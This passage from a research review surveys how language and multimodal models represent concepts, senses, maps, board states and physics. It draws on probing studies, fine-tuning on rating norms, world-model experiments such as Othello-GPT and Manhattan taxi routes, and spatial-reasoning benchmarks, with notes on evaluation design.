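Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found much closer agreement in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* by reading concepts from inside a model instead of asking for ratings. They showed Llama 3 70B, a model trained only to predict text, a few definitions paired with the right words, followed by a new definition, such as "Earth's natural satellite" for the moon. They recorded the internal activity from which the model produced its answer and used that as the model's version of the concept.

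These internal concepts sorted objects into human categories such as animals and food with about 91% accuracy. They also placed objects on scales much as people do, for example ranking animals by speed. Across 52 such scales, the median correlation with human ratings was 0.82. The concepts also helped predict brain scans of people looking at pictures of the objects, especially in areas that respond to what an object is.

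The gaps that remained were mostly visual. In one test, people picked the odd one out of three pictured objects. The model's concepts predicted 52.4% of their choices. Guessing would predict 33.3%, and the best possible score is about 67.7% because people disagree with each other. The model did worst where people had relied on colour or texture. Xu, Zhang and colleagues compare this with how blind and sighted people differ in their knowledge of colour.

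This study and the ratings study conflict less than their titles suggest. Text describes most of what makes a cheetah similar to a lion, such as that both are large hunting cats that live on grassland. That knowledge raises a model's score on a test that covers everything people know about objects. The Lancaster norms separately measure touch, smell and the use of each body part, and text contains less information about these. Xu, Zhang and colleagues also warn that a model does not necessarily use these internal concepts when it writes ordinary text.

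### Knowledge that models have but do not volunteer

In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) tested that possibility directly on 21 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In the first of three experiments, they asked each model to list four properties or situations that came to mind for each of 293 abstract nouns. The instructions gave "sympathy" as an example, with the answers "hug", "friends", "joy" and "sun". A hug is something people can feel, friends are social, joy is an inner state, and the sun is only an association.

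The researchers sorted every answer into one of these four categories. For each category, they checked whether the words that drew many such answers from people also drew many from a model. Averaged over the categories, the best model's correlation with people was 0.37, whereas two groups of people would correlate at about 0.97. The models gave more associations than people, and fewer emotions and other inner states. They gave roughly as many sensory and movement answers as people, but often for different words.

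Larger models did no better than smaller ones. The models also resembled each other far more than they resembled people, which matters when one model grades another's answers. A language model sorted the answers here too, but when the researchers re-sorted three models' answers by hand, the average correlation changed by only 0.014.

The researchers then asked the same models to rate 751 nouns from 1 to 7 on 14 qualities, using statements such as "I relate this word with human emotion." Agreement with people rose sharply, to 0.76 for the best model. Chlapanis and colleagues put the human ceiling at about 0.89 in their main text and 0.78 in an appendix, so the best model was either close to human agreement or almost level with it.

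The table shows five of the models. The last two columns break down the ratings in the third column.

| Model | Listing properties | Rating, all 14 qualities | Rating, senses | Rating, movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.28 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.26 | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.30 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.43 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.37 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
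| Gemma 3 4B | 0.27 | 0.30 | −0.09 | 0.49 |

When a model accurately rates how strongly people connect words with emotion but lists few emotions itself, the most likely explanation is that it has learned these connections but uses them only when the question mentions emotion. It could not rate the words well without having learned them. The model that recommended a bulb for a lamp on an unstable stack had the same kind of blind spot, which an evaluator who asks only direct questions would miss.

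The comparison has weaknesses. The two tasks used different words, and only the listing task was limited to abstract nouns. In the first listing experiment, the human answers came from a German study, while the models worked from English translations. But a second listing experiment, based on an English-language study, gave a similar result, with a best model score of 0.36 against a human figure of 0.91. The human ceilings also measure agreement between whole groups, so one person listing four properties would fall short of them too. Finally, a model's list can be unusual without being wrong, as when it answers "court" for "justice" where many people would answer "anger".

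Chlapanis and colleagues argue that the gap is specific to abstract concepts, but their figures for the concrete words in the second listing experiment don't fully support this. The best model reached 0.53 on those words, compared with 0.92 for people. That gap is smaller than the one for abstract concepts, but still large.

The ratings also suggest that strong models largely no longer have the sensory weakness that Xu, Peng and colleagues found in 2023, at least when asked directly. They are still weak on movement. Llama's and Qwen's larger versions did worse on it than their smaller ones, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored only 0.12. But the ratings cover movement with a single question, whether people relate a word to their own motion, whereas the Lancaster norms cover five parts of the body. That question's ambiguity could have lowered the scores.

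The researchers looked for the missing knowledge inside two small models, Gemma 3 4B and 12B, using sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. People can often work out what a feature responds to. For each of 426 nouns strongly tied to the senses, inner states, social life or abstract ideas, the researchers wrote sentences that ended in the noun, removed it, and recorded which features were active just before the model would have produced it. Then they checked whether those features also tracked people's ratings of the 751 nouns when the model was about to list properties.

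For most qualities, including the senses, the best features correlated with human ratings at 0.6 to 0.8, even though the smaller model's own sensory ratings had no useful relation to people's. Artificially strengthening a feature made the model list more properties of the matching kind. The models therefore contained information that did not appear in their lists or, in some cases, in their ratings.

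But a feature that tracks sensory ratings may not represent a sensation. One sensory feature responded mainly to edible foods. People rate food words high on taste, so this feature could match their ratings without containing anything about how food tastes. Chlapanis and colleagues treat this part of their work as exploratory and did not run it on any of the largest models.

### Training a model on human ratings

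If the knowledge is partly there, extra training might bring it out. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) tried this by fine-tuning GPT-4o mini, which means training the already trained model further on a small set of examples. The examples were people's ratings of 2,358 English words on the 11 Lancaster qualities. They then tested the fine-tuned model on 1,572 other words.

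Fine-tuning raised the correlation between the distances separating words in the model's ratings and those in people's ratings from 0.19 to 0.72. A version trained on Dutch ratings reached 0.58 on the English words. The Dutch ratings covered only the senses, yet that version also improved on movement, from 0.11 to 0.35. The model could not have memorised ratings for the test words during this training, so it must have combined what it learned from the examples with information it already had about the test words.

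A third version, trained on multiple-choice questions about sensory knowledge, improved much less. On 5 of the 11 qualities, its ratings were no better than the original model's. This suggests that fine-tuning mostly taught the model the specific task it was trained on. The researchers describe the overall result as narrowing the "embodiment gap". A more cautious reading is that the model learned to turn scattered knowledge about words into the ratings people give.

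The original model's low scores support that reading. Although GPT-4o mini can take in images, its correlation with people on vision was −0.08, far below GPT-4's in the earlier study. Prompting may explain part of the gap between the two models. Wu and colleagues asked about one word at a time, whereas Xu, Peng and colleagues used lists that opened with a few clear examples of how to use the scale. Worked examples similarly raised PaLM's scores on typical colours.

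Fine-tuning also makes norms less useful as a test. The Lancaster norms are public, and a developer may have trained a model on them, deliberately or not. *Chinese sensorimotor and embodiment norms for 3,000 lexicalized concepts* (2026) avoided this problem by using simple word vectors instead of large language models, which also ruled out any influence from images. That approach can measure how much sensory information text contains, but not what a particular commercial model has learned. To test that, an evaluator would need to collect new ratings and keep them private.

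### Rating "grasp" and being able to grasp

As a check on their main results, Xu, Peng and colleagues had GPT-4 rate words for "grasp", a quality from another set of norms. Its ratings correlated with people's at 0.88. The ratings evidently reflect which things people pick up with their hands, but they contain no information about where the fingers go, how hard to squeeze, or what to do when the object starts to slip.

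People's ratings don't measure their skill either. Someone who has never held an egg can rate "egg" as strongly connected with the hand, and a pastry chef who cracks hundreds a day would probably give the same rating. Norms record how strongly people associate a word with a part of the body, averaged across people with different levels of skill. A low score can therefore point to knowledge that needs closer testing, but a high score is no evidence that a model could guide someone through a delicate task or control a robot's hand.

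## Looking inside the model for maps and physical states

When Chlapanis and colleagues looked inside Gemma, they found features that tracked human ratings even where the model's own ratings did not. Researchers have similarly searched models for information about where cities lie, which squares of a game board are occupied and which of two objects is further away. These facts suit the method because researchers can write down the right answers. The usual tool is a linear probe, which makes its prediction using only a weighted sum of the model's activations.

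### How a linear probe works

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, looked for a map of the world inside Llama 2, a family of language models from Meta. They ran each place's name through a model and, at every layer (each successive stage of the model's computation), saved the vector of internal activity at the name's last token. For each layer, the vectors form a table *A* with one row per place. A second table, *Y*, holds each place's true latitude and longitude.

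The probe is a set of weights, *W*, that turns activity into coordinates. Fitting it means finding the weights that make this quantity as small as possible:

‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖²

The first term is the total squared error. The second penalises large weights, and λ sets how heavily. Without the penalty, a probe with thousands of weights could fit accidental features of the places it was trained on. This method is ridge regression, and its exact solution is W = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹AᵀY, where *I* is the identity matrix.

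Suppose a tiny model had only two numbers of activity, *a*₁ and *a*₂, for each city:

| City | a₁ | a₂ | Latitude | Longitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oslo | 3.55 | 2.45 | 60 | 11 |
| Madrid | 1.80 | 2.20 | 40 | −4 |
| Cairo | 3.05 | −0.05 | 30 | 31 |

Ignoring the penalty, the fitted probe is latitude = 10a₁ + 10a₂ and longitude = 10a₁ − 10a₂. The latitude comes from combining the two numbers, not from either one alone. The researcher then tests the probe on a city not used in the fitting. If Vienna's activity is (3.1, 1.6), the probe's prediction is 47° north and 15° east, one degree off in both latitude and longitude. Predictions for many such held-out places are usually scored with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average.

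### Controls and causal tests

A high score could reflect what the probe learned during fitting, not what the model encodes. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduces a control task that gives each word a random label and keeps that label wherever the word appears. The model cannot have learned these labels, so any success comes from what the probe learned during fitting. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. A probe that scores 95% on the real labels and 90% on the random ones has a selectivity of only 5 percentage points.

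*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that such a control task is unlike any natural task because the best way to solve it is pure memorisation. Researchers can avoid this problem by instead comparing the results with those from the same probe on an untrained copy of the network, or on simple word vectors that represent each word the same way in every context.

*World Properties without World Models* (2026) found that a probe could recover some latitude and longitude even from word vectors. Removing the part of the vectors associated with country names worsened the probe's predictions more than removing the part associated with comparable random words. Recovering a map from a model is therefore weak evidence that the model has learned more than which words go with which places.

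A probe can pass these checks even if the model doesn't use the information. To find out whether it does, researchers change the activity and see if the output changes as expected. In the example above, adding 0.5 to both of Vienna's numbers moves it 10 degrees north without changing its longitude. If the model uses this combination as latitude, its answers about Vienna's winters should change.

In general, if *h* is the activity and *d* is a direction of length 1 that the probe has identified, researchers can push the activity along that direction or remove the direction altogether:

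push: h′ = h + αd

remove: h′ = h − ((h − μ)·d)d

Here α sets the strength of the push and μ is the average activity. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) used these edits to control the language a model writes in. Because any large change might disrupt a model, it also tried random pushes of the same size. An effect counts as evidence only if the random pushes do not produce it.

### A board game learned from lists of moves

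Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) applied all these steps to a small network called Othello-GPT in *Emergent World Representations*. In the board game Othello, players place discs on an 8 × 8 board, and each move flips the opponent's discs that it traps in a line. The network was trained on 20 million random legal games, given only as lists of moves such as "E3", with no board or rules. After training, its top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before. Memorised games cannot explain this, because a version trained without one of the four possible opening moves, and so without a quarter of all possible games, had an error rate of only 0.02%.

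The researchers trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong on at least 20% of squares, not much better than the roughly 27% on an untrained network. A more flexible probe, itself a small neural network, was wrong on only 1.7% at the best layer, compared with about 26% on an untrained network.

Next they changed the network's activity until the probe's output for one square changed, and compared the predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The edit reduced the average number of errors, counting both missing and extra moves, from 2.68 to 0.12. The edit worked equally well for boards that no legal game could produce. The network was therefore using its record of the board to predict moves.

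The linear probes had failed because the researchers labelled discs by colour. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found a linear representation of the board in the same network when they labelled each disc "mine" or "theirs" relative to the player about to move. The network represents discs this way, and black switches between "mine" and "theirs" with each move, so no single weighted sum can recover the colour.

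Larger models can learn the board too. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on the game, including Llama 2 and Qwen 2.5, and recovered the board layout with up to 99% accuracy. However, a list of Othello moves determines the board, while a written description of a storeroom usually leaves out where most of the boxes are. These experiments show that predicting the next token can produce a world model, but they don't show that ordinary text contains enough information to produce one of any given subject.

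### Places, dates, colours and directions

Gurnee and Tegmark's models had learned from ordinary text. The table gives held-out results for the largest, Llama 2 70B.

| What the probe predicted | Items | R², linear probe | R², flexible probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location of places worldwide | 39,585 | 0.911 | 0.926 |
| Location of places in the United States | 29,997 | 0.864 | 0.869 |
| Location of places in New York City | 19,838 | 0.359 | 0.312 |
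| Year of death of historical figures | 37,539 | 0.835 | 0.839 |
| Release date of songs, films and books | 31,321 | 0.885 | 0.884 |
| Date of news headlines | 28,389 | 0.746 | 0.739 |

The flexible probes did little better than the linear ones, so most of the information either kind could recover was available as a weighted sum of the model's activations. The map was much poorer for New York, where many of the places were obscure schools and public buildings. Asking the model for a place's coordinates made little difference to the probe's accuracy, but putting ten random tokens before the place's name lowered it.

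A model that knew only which country each place was in could still score well, because the probe could learn to put every place at the centre of its country. To check for this, Gurnee and Tegmark left out one country at a time when fitting the probe. For each place, they then measured the share of other places that the probe put closer to that place's true location than it put the place itself. For Llama 2 70B, the share rose from 7.1% to 16.4% when the country was left out, against 50% for random predictions. The probe tended to put the missing country in the right direction relative to others but not at the right spot. The researchers call this weak evidence that the model itself had learned the layout. In the same test with New York boroughs, the share was 43.3%, close to chance.

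They also found individual neurons whose activity tracked location or date. Holding one "time neuron" in the smallest Llama 2 at different values changed the decade the model predicted for a song, a film and a book. When they switched off one "space neuron", many of the predictions that suffered most were about local climates. These results are evidence that models use the information, but they cover only a handful of neurons and examples. The researchers point out that a good probe score alone does not mean that a model uses the information.

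A flat map may also be the wrong shape to look for, because longitudes of 179° east and 179° west are only two degrees apart but are recorded as 179 and −179. *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings* (2026) found signs that a model represents longitude as a loop. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) used Gurnee and Tegmark's data to find curved representations of time and place in Llama 2 7B.

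Patel and Pavlick (2022), in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, instead put the mapping into the prompt. They drew small grids out of text characters, with one special character whose position stood for a direction such as "left" or "north-east". Coelho Mollo and Millière report that models given examples of only some directions could name other, related directions in new grids.

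Patel and Pavlick gave GPT-3 sixty pairs of colour names and RGB codes (the amounts of red, green and blue) from one part of the spectrum, then asked it to name colours from another part by their codes. According to *Representation in large language models* (2025), the right name was among the model's top three answers 34% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. The scoring was strict, so "wine" counted as wrong if the expected answer was "dark red".

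Because GPT-3 could have memorised RGB codes from the web, the researchers also tested it with systematically swapped codes that preserved the relations between colours. Memorised pairs don't help with the swapped codes, but knowing how colours relate still does. Coelho Mollo and Millière took the colour results as a sign that GPT-3's colour words were arranged much like the RGB codes. Text does not cover all colours equally well. *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* found that models' colour words matched human perception better for warm colours than for cool colours.

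### Taxi routes through Manhattan

A model can give excellent directions even if its internal map is poor. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained networks on turn-by-turn routes between taxi pick-up and drop-off points across Manhattan's 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. One network learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes with some variation, and a third from random walks. The network trained on shortest routes found the shortest route on 97% of new trips. Nearly all the turns the networks predicted were legal, and a linear probe correctly identified the taxi's current intersection in 91% to 99% of cases.

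Checking whether a model's moves are legal can be a very weak test. The researchers imagine a version of Connect Four with 1,000 rows. A program that picks columns at random would make a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because the columns are hardly ever full. They therefore tested what they call compression, which means that two routes to the same intersection, with the same destination, should allow exactly the same continuations. On a scale from 0 to 1, the three networks scored 0.10, 0.05 and 0.50.

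The map that the researchers reconstructed from the third network's routes had streets running in impossible directions and crossing over others. A map reconstructed from correct routes with random errors added at the same rate was much closer to the real one. The researchers also forced detours by replacing some turns with random legal ones. The share of valid routes from the shortest-route network fell from 99% to 69% when they replaced 1% of turns, and to 8% when they replaced 10%. Large language models had a similar weakness on seating puzzles. GPT-4 solved every puzzle when the clues were complete but scored only 0.21 on compression.

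Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) re-examined the taxi networks in *World Modeling in Transformers* and partly reversed the earlier conclusion. They found a highly accurate map inside the network trained on random wanderings. They could read 99.6% of intersections from its activity with at least 90% accuracy. When they edited the activity to put the taxi at a different intersection, the network's next turn was correct for the new position in 93% of trials, compared with 8% when the edit used a random intersection.

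Beckmann and colleagues trace most of this network's errors to failures in tracking its position on the map. Training rides typically started 9 moves from their destination, but the trips used to draw the map were typically 32 moves long. Deep into a long trip, the signal for the current intersection weakened, and signals for other intersections interfered with it. Strengthening the correct signal raised the share of trips without an illegal turn from 91.5% to 97.3%, but success on detours rose only from 63.1% to 71.9%, so the tracking failures explain some of the errors but perhaps not all of them.

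The networks trained on shortest routes did much worse on the same checks. Beckmann and colleagues could reliably read only 12.7% and 17.1% of the intersections in these networks, which almost always failed under heavy detours. Vafa, Chen and colleagues' conclusion holds up better for these networks, which were the ones that had learned to find the shortest route. The earlier probe's 91% accuracy on one of them had given little indication of these weaknesses, although the two studies trained and scored their readouts differently.

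The length of the test trips matters as much to an evaluator as the probing. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) repeated the taxi task with trips no longer than those in training, so that difficulty with long-range planning would not be mistaken for a faulty map.

### Planetary orbits and the wrong law

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a network that predicts planets' positions has learned why they move as they do. They trained one on 10 million simulated solar systems, and its predictions reached an R² above 0.9999. Newton's law says that the force between a planet and its sun depends on their masses and the distance between them:

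F = G m₁m₂ / r²

The researchers trained the network further on a small number of true forces and checked how it predicted the rest. This test, which they call an inductive bias probe, examines what a model learns from a few new examples, while a linear probe examines what can be read from the model's existing activity. A model that works from masses, positions and speeds should treat two situations alike when those quantities match.

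A program that searched for a formula to fit the orbit network's force predictions did not recover Newton's law. It produced a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, including F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which leaves out distance. The same search did recover Newton's law from the predictions of a simple comparison method that had the true masses, positions and speeds. In a smaller test, OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro received 450 positions from each of five orbits, with the force given for 10 of them, and mostly filled in the rest badly. The prompt did not say that the numbers were forces, so the models also had to recognise the problem.

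The Othello results in the same paper by Vafa, Chang and colleagues are more mixed than its main finding. When a network reconstructed the board wrongly, the wrong board often allowed the same legal moves as the right one, which suggests that the network had learned just enough to choose a move. But earlier training on the game helped a network learn to answer new questions about the board. One such network judged which colour had more discs with 95.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for one trained from scratch.

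In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the orbit failure to how the network received its data. The original experiment had cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token, so at the start of training neighbouring positions were as unrelated as distant ones. A linear probe for position reached an R² of only 0.86, so its estimates were too rough to calculate distances well.

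Liu, Sanborn and colleagues used a simplified version of the task and gave their networks plain coordinates, with some noise added during training. A network given 100 past positions represented the size and shape of each elliptical orbit, as Kepler described them, with an R² of about 0.998. Its R² for force was about 0.9. When the researchers gave the network only the last two positions, the pattern reversed, and the R² for force rose to about 0.999. The network given 100 positions also predicted orbits more accurately. A tester who probed it only for Newton's forces would have missed its nearly perfect representation of the ellipses.

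### Probing recent language and multimodal models

The taxi and orbit networks each do a single job, so they are only a guide to what general models might do. In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025) gave text models descriptions of where objects were and recovered the positions from the models' internal activity with linear probes. They also edited that activity to test whether the models use these positions, and concluded that language models contain linear models of space. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) used written walking directions and reports that a probe could read from the activity whether the route ended ahead of or behind its start. All the questions had the same format, so the probe could not succeed just by recognising the type of task.

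Multimodal models provide the clearest cases of knowledge that a behavioural test misses. *Mechanistic Diagnostics of Spatial Lexical Bias* (2026) added a third spatial option to questions about pictures, and seven models often switched to the new, wrong answer. On those failures, a probe trained on other scenes still identified the true relation with 99.8% accuracy, so the models had the relation available even when they answered wrongly. With a blank picture, the probe's accuracy fell to 13.7%, below the 25% expected by chance, and probes trained on shuffled labels also did no better than chance.

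The gap between the probe and the model's own answers is often smaller. *CueClash* (2026) tested statements about depth where a cue in the flat picture suggested the wrong answer. A probe classified 65.8% of them correctly, compared with 51.0% for the model's own answers. The paper claims only that information from the picture reaches the language model, not that the model builds a better layout than the picture provides.

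The strength of a probe signal is also a poor guide to behaviour. In *Seeing Right, Writing Wrong* (2026), the model whose probe signal depended most on the image, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, answered at chance (53.4% correct). Causal tests are more informative. *Knowing Isn't Always Saying* (2026) shifted the activity for an object towards the wrong quarter of the picture. This lowered accuracy by 8 to 21 percentage points in nine of ten models. In the tenth, accuracy on direct answers did not fall.

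Models may also fail to use what they have just learned from a prompt. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) found that open-weight models, which anyone can download and inspect, encoded new patterns from the prompt but struggled to apply them. Leading commercial reasoning models could not apply such patterns reliably either, although outsiders could not check what those models had encoded.

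A failed probe is harder to interpret. In *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026), linear probes on the V-JEPA family of video models scored only 43% to 48% on one physics test, while probes that could combine information across time scored above 93%. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) adds that a probe can fail because of pooling, which combines the vectors for many parts of a picture into one before the probe is applied.

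Sometimes there is stronger evidence that a model has really lost information. *When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (2026) examined how CLIP, a model trained on images and captions, processes a caption. A flexible probe found more spatial information than a linear one in the early layers, but almost none of this advantage remained by the end. Neither probe did as well as a linear probe given a list of the caption's words. The paper concludes that CLIP's final summary of the caption lacks the spatial relation, rather than encoding it in a complicated form.

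Probing a model at several stages can also show where it loses information. *Pixels to Principles* (2025) tested multimodal models on videos of physically possible and impossible events. Probes told the two apart with up to 85% accuracy in the part of the model that processes images, but usually did worse after the model converted that part's output into input for its language part. Training on more written physics problems would probably not fix that kind of blind spot.

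### What an evaluator can conclude from a probe

What a probe result means depends on how the model answered.

| Result | What it supports | What to try next |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers, but the probe succeeds and passes its controls | The information is present at that point in the model | Edit the activity, and put more effort into elicitation |
| Wrong answers, and a linear probe fails | The knowledge may be absent, or stored in another form | Other layers, other labels and a more flexible probe |
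| Right answers, but the probe fails | The probe is looking in the wrong place or form, or the model uses a shortcut | Questions that the likely shortcut would get wrong |
| Right answers, and the probe succeeds | The model may have a world model, but may not use it | Detours, unusual cases and different descriptions of the same situation |
| Editing the activity changes the answers as predicted, and random edits do not | The model uses the information on the inputs tested | The same edits on longer or less familiar inputs |

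The first row matters most for safety. If a model fails a test of some dangerous skill but a probe finds the relevant knowledge, recording the skill as absent could give false reassurance. But the probe does not show that anyone could get the model to perform the skill, or that the model has the other knowledge the task requires. A failed probe on its own should never count as evidence that a model is safe.

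The method has two practical limits. Outside evaluators usually cannot see the internal activity of leading commercial models, so they depend on the developer for access or have to test a weaker open-weight model. A probe also needs a list of right answers to train on. Latitudes and board positions are easy to list, but measurements of force in skilled work are scarce. Without them, an evaluator cannot train a probe for that knowledge, even if the model has some of it.

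## Testing spatial and physical reasoning with text, images and video

Evaluators who cannot probe a model's internals have to judge its spatial and physical knowledge from its answers. They can mark these answers reliably because geometry or a physics simulator supplies the correct ones, but mistakes are harder to interpret. If a model is shown a picture of a room and asked where a box would appear from the opposite end, it may put the box on the wrong side because it misread the picture, or because it located the box correctly but failed to work out the new view.

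### A viewpoint change in words and in a picture

An evaluator might test whether a model can work out how a storeroom looks from a different position. The text version of the question is a floor plan in which L marks a ladder, D a door and B a box.

```
.  .  L  .  .
.  .  .  .  .
.  .  .  .  B
.  .  .  .  .
.  .  D  .  .
```

Someone stands at the ladder, facing the door. The model has to determine whether the box is 45° to the left, 45° to the right, 135° to the left or 135° to the right.

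Measured clockwise from the top of the plan, the door lies at 180° and the box at 135°. Subtracting one from the other gives the direction of the box relative to the person:

135° − 180° = −45°

The minus sign means anticlockwise, so the box is 45° to the left. The wrong options help diagnose mistakes. A model that treats the top of the plan as straight ahead would choose 135° to the right. One that makes the turn correctly but confuses left and right would choose 45° to the right.

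The picture version is a drawing of the same room from above, with the same question and options. A harder version uses an eye-level view. *Imaginative Perception Tokens Enhance Spatial Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* (Bigverdi et al., 2026) uses this kind of view, marks a spot on the floor with an X, and asks whether an object would be nearer or further away, or to the left or right, for someone standing there.

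Questions about left and right are harder. Adults can tell whether something is in front of another person by following that person's line of sight. *Visuospatial Perspective Taking in Multimodal Language Models* (2026) reports that to judge that person's left and right, they have to set aside their own view and mentally rotate the scene. A model could therefore do well on "in front or behind" questions and still confuse a worker's left and right, directing them to the wrong shelf.

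Ramakrishnan, Wijmans and colleagues (2025), in *Does Spatial Cognition Emerge in Frontier Models?*, used questions of this kind in a benchmark called SPACE. With pictures, people chose the right angle 80% of the time and GPT-4o 26.5%, where guessing gives 25%. With text grids, people scored 75% and GPT-4o 55.5%. A correction for guessing makes the contrast clearer. If *a* is accuracy and *c* is the chance level, then

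skill = (a − c) / (1 − c)

On this scale, guessing scores 0 and a perfect result scores 1. GPT-4o scored 0.02 with pictures and 0.41 with text, compared with 0.73 and 0.67 for people. GPT-4o could often work out the new viewpoint, but only when the grid gave the position of every object. Testers who used only pictures would have concluded that it lacked this ability.

That comparison is fair only if the two versions are about equally hard. In SPACE's mental rotation test, the pictures show three-dimensional shapes, while the text version uses flat grids of numbers, so a better text score partly reflects an easier task.

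Other parts of SPACE come from research on animals. In one, the model watches a walk through a building that takes an unnecessarily long route, and then has to find a shortcut. GPT-4o scored 6.4 out of 100 on a measure that rewards short, successful routes. After a similar walk, it judged the direction of a landmark correctly 32.0% of the time, compared with 82.8% for people. But several models matched or beat people at finding symbols in a text grid, getting more than 95% correct. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

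EWoK, which Ramakrishnan and colleagues cite as earlier work, is a written test of basic physical, spatial and social knowledge. A written test can't separate a model's ability to see from its ability to reason, but it is the natural choice when users will describe a situation to the model rather than photograph it.

### Guessing, shortcuts and human baselines

A test needs enough questions to distinguish a weak ability from luck. On 100 questions with four options each, a model that guesses will usually score between 17% and 34%, so a score of 30% is weak evidence of ability.

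Guessing can also be the wrong baseline, because the wording of a question may give away part of the answer. In *Seeking in Space* (2026), models explore a scene before they answer questions about it. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 74.0%, compared with 26.2% for guessing. In a "blind" condition, without the views of the scene, it still scored 44.1%, compared with 28.0% for guessing. The 48-point lead over chance in the full test therefore overstates how much the model gained from seeing the scene. Evaluators should routinely rerun such tests without the images, which takes little effort.

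*Seeking in Space* also separates choosing where to look from reasoning about what is there. GPT-6 Luna, one of OpenAI's smaller models, scored 54.0% with views from a random walk but 40.3% when it chose its own views.

People make mistakes too, so models should be compared with measured human scores rather than a perfect score. In *StateSight*, Lin (2026) gave 30 adults puzzles that included counting the connected grey regions in a 10 × 10 grid. They averaged 64.3% on this task without pencil and paper, while GPT-5.5 scored 28.3% and Claude Sonnet 5 scored 7.3%.

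Lin switched off the models' reasoning and limited their answers to 128 and 64 tokens, so those scores show only how well the models count regions without working through the problem. A safety evaluator usually needs to know what models can do when they have space to reason. *FlowBench* (2026) uses a better design. It runs commercial models, including GPT-6 Astra, on the same prompts once at the lowest reasoning setting and once at the highest, so that any difference in score comes from the setting.

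### Presentation and answer format

*PolyComp* (Patel, 2026) tested how much presentation matters when the problem stays the same. Each of the 120 problems shows a solid made of small cubes and four pairs of pieces, and the model has to pick the pair that fits together to make the solid. Patel showed every problem in three ways: as one combined image, as five images with neutral labels, and as five images with labels such as "Target" and "Option A".

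GPT-5.6 Sol scored 45.0% with the combined image and 53.3% with neutrally labelled separate images. Claude Fable 5 went from 34.2% with the combined image to 42.5% with descriptive labels. Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed close to the 25% chance level throughout. With only 120 problems, the eight-point gains for GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 are compatible with no effect. The shape of the solid made a much bigger difference. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 81.0% of the problems in one family of shapes and 34.4% of those based on rectangular loops.

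The overall scores in Patel's test are also low by design. He chose 100 of the problems because GPT-5.5 had got them wrong, and the other 20 because they had taken it the longest to solve. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 50.0% across all three presentations of these unusually hard puzzles, and there is no formal human baseline for comparison.

The form of the answer can also matter. Most spatial benchmarks require a letter, a number or a set of coordinates, although a person asked where to grip a pan would point. *Show, Don't Tell* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) introduces SpatialGen-Bench, which lets image-generating models draw their answers in a fixed format, such as a mark on an object or a line for a route. Software then converts each drawing into an answer that the original scoring rule can grade.

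Across 14 kinds of task, people scored 87.8, GPT-5.4 answering in text scored 61.0, and GPT Image 2 answering in pictures scored 54.5. The gap between people and the best models was widest on questions about perspective, at 51 points. GPT Image 2 solved 71 of the 470 questions that GPT-5.4 got wrong, and GPT-5.4 solved 96 that GPT Image 2 got wrong.

Those are two different models, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of drawing. SenseNova-Vision allows a closer comparison because it can answer by drawing or in text. It scored 32.7 overall when it drew and 46.8 when it wrote, but drawing raised its score on judging depth by 50 points, and it solved 78 questions by drawing that it had missed in text. A tester who accepted only written answers would have recorded some of those abilities as missing. The model did better in text on tasks that required comparing sizes, counting or checking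 whether something would fit.

When a model answers with a drawing, its score also depends on what reads the drawing. Wang and colleagues rescored the same drawings from six image generators, replacing their task-specific software with general vision-language models. JoyAI-Image rose from fifth place to first with one of these readers, while Seedream 4.5 came first with another. A ranking that depends on a single AI reader may therefore reflect the reader as much as the generators.

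### Results from June to November 2026

*SpatialWorld* (Gao, Qu and colleagues, June 2026) tested 15 agents on 760 tasks in simulated homes, streets and games. The best agent, the 2025 model GPT-5, completed only 17.4% of them. The agents received first-person images and replied with actions such as moving, turning or picking something up. Software checked whether the final state of the simulation met the goal, so an agent could succeed through any sequence of actions.

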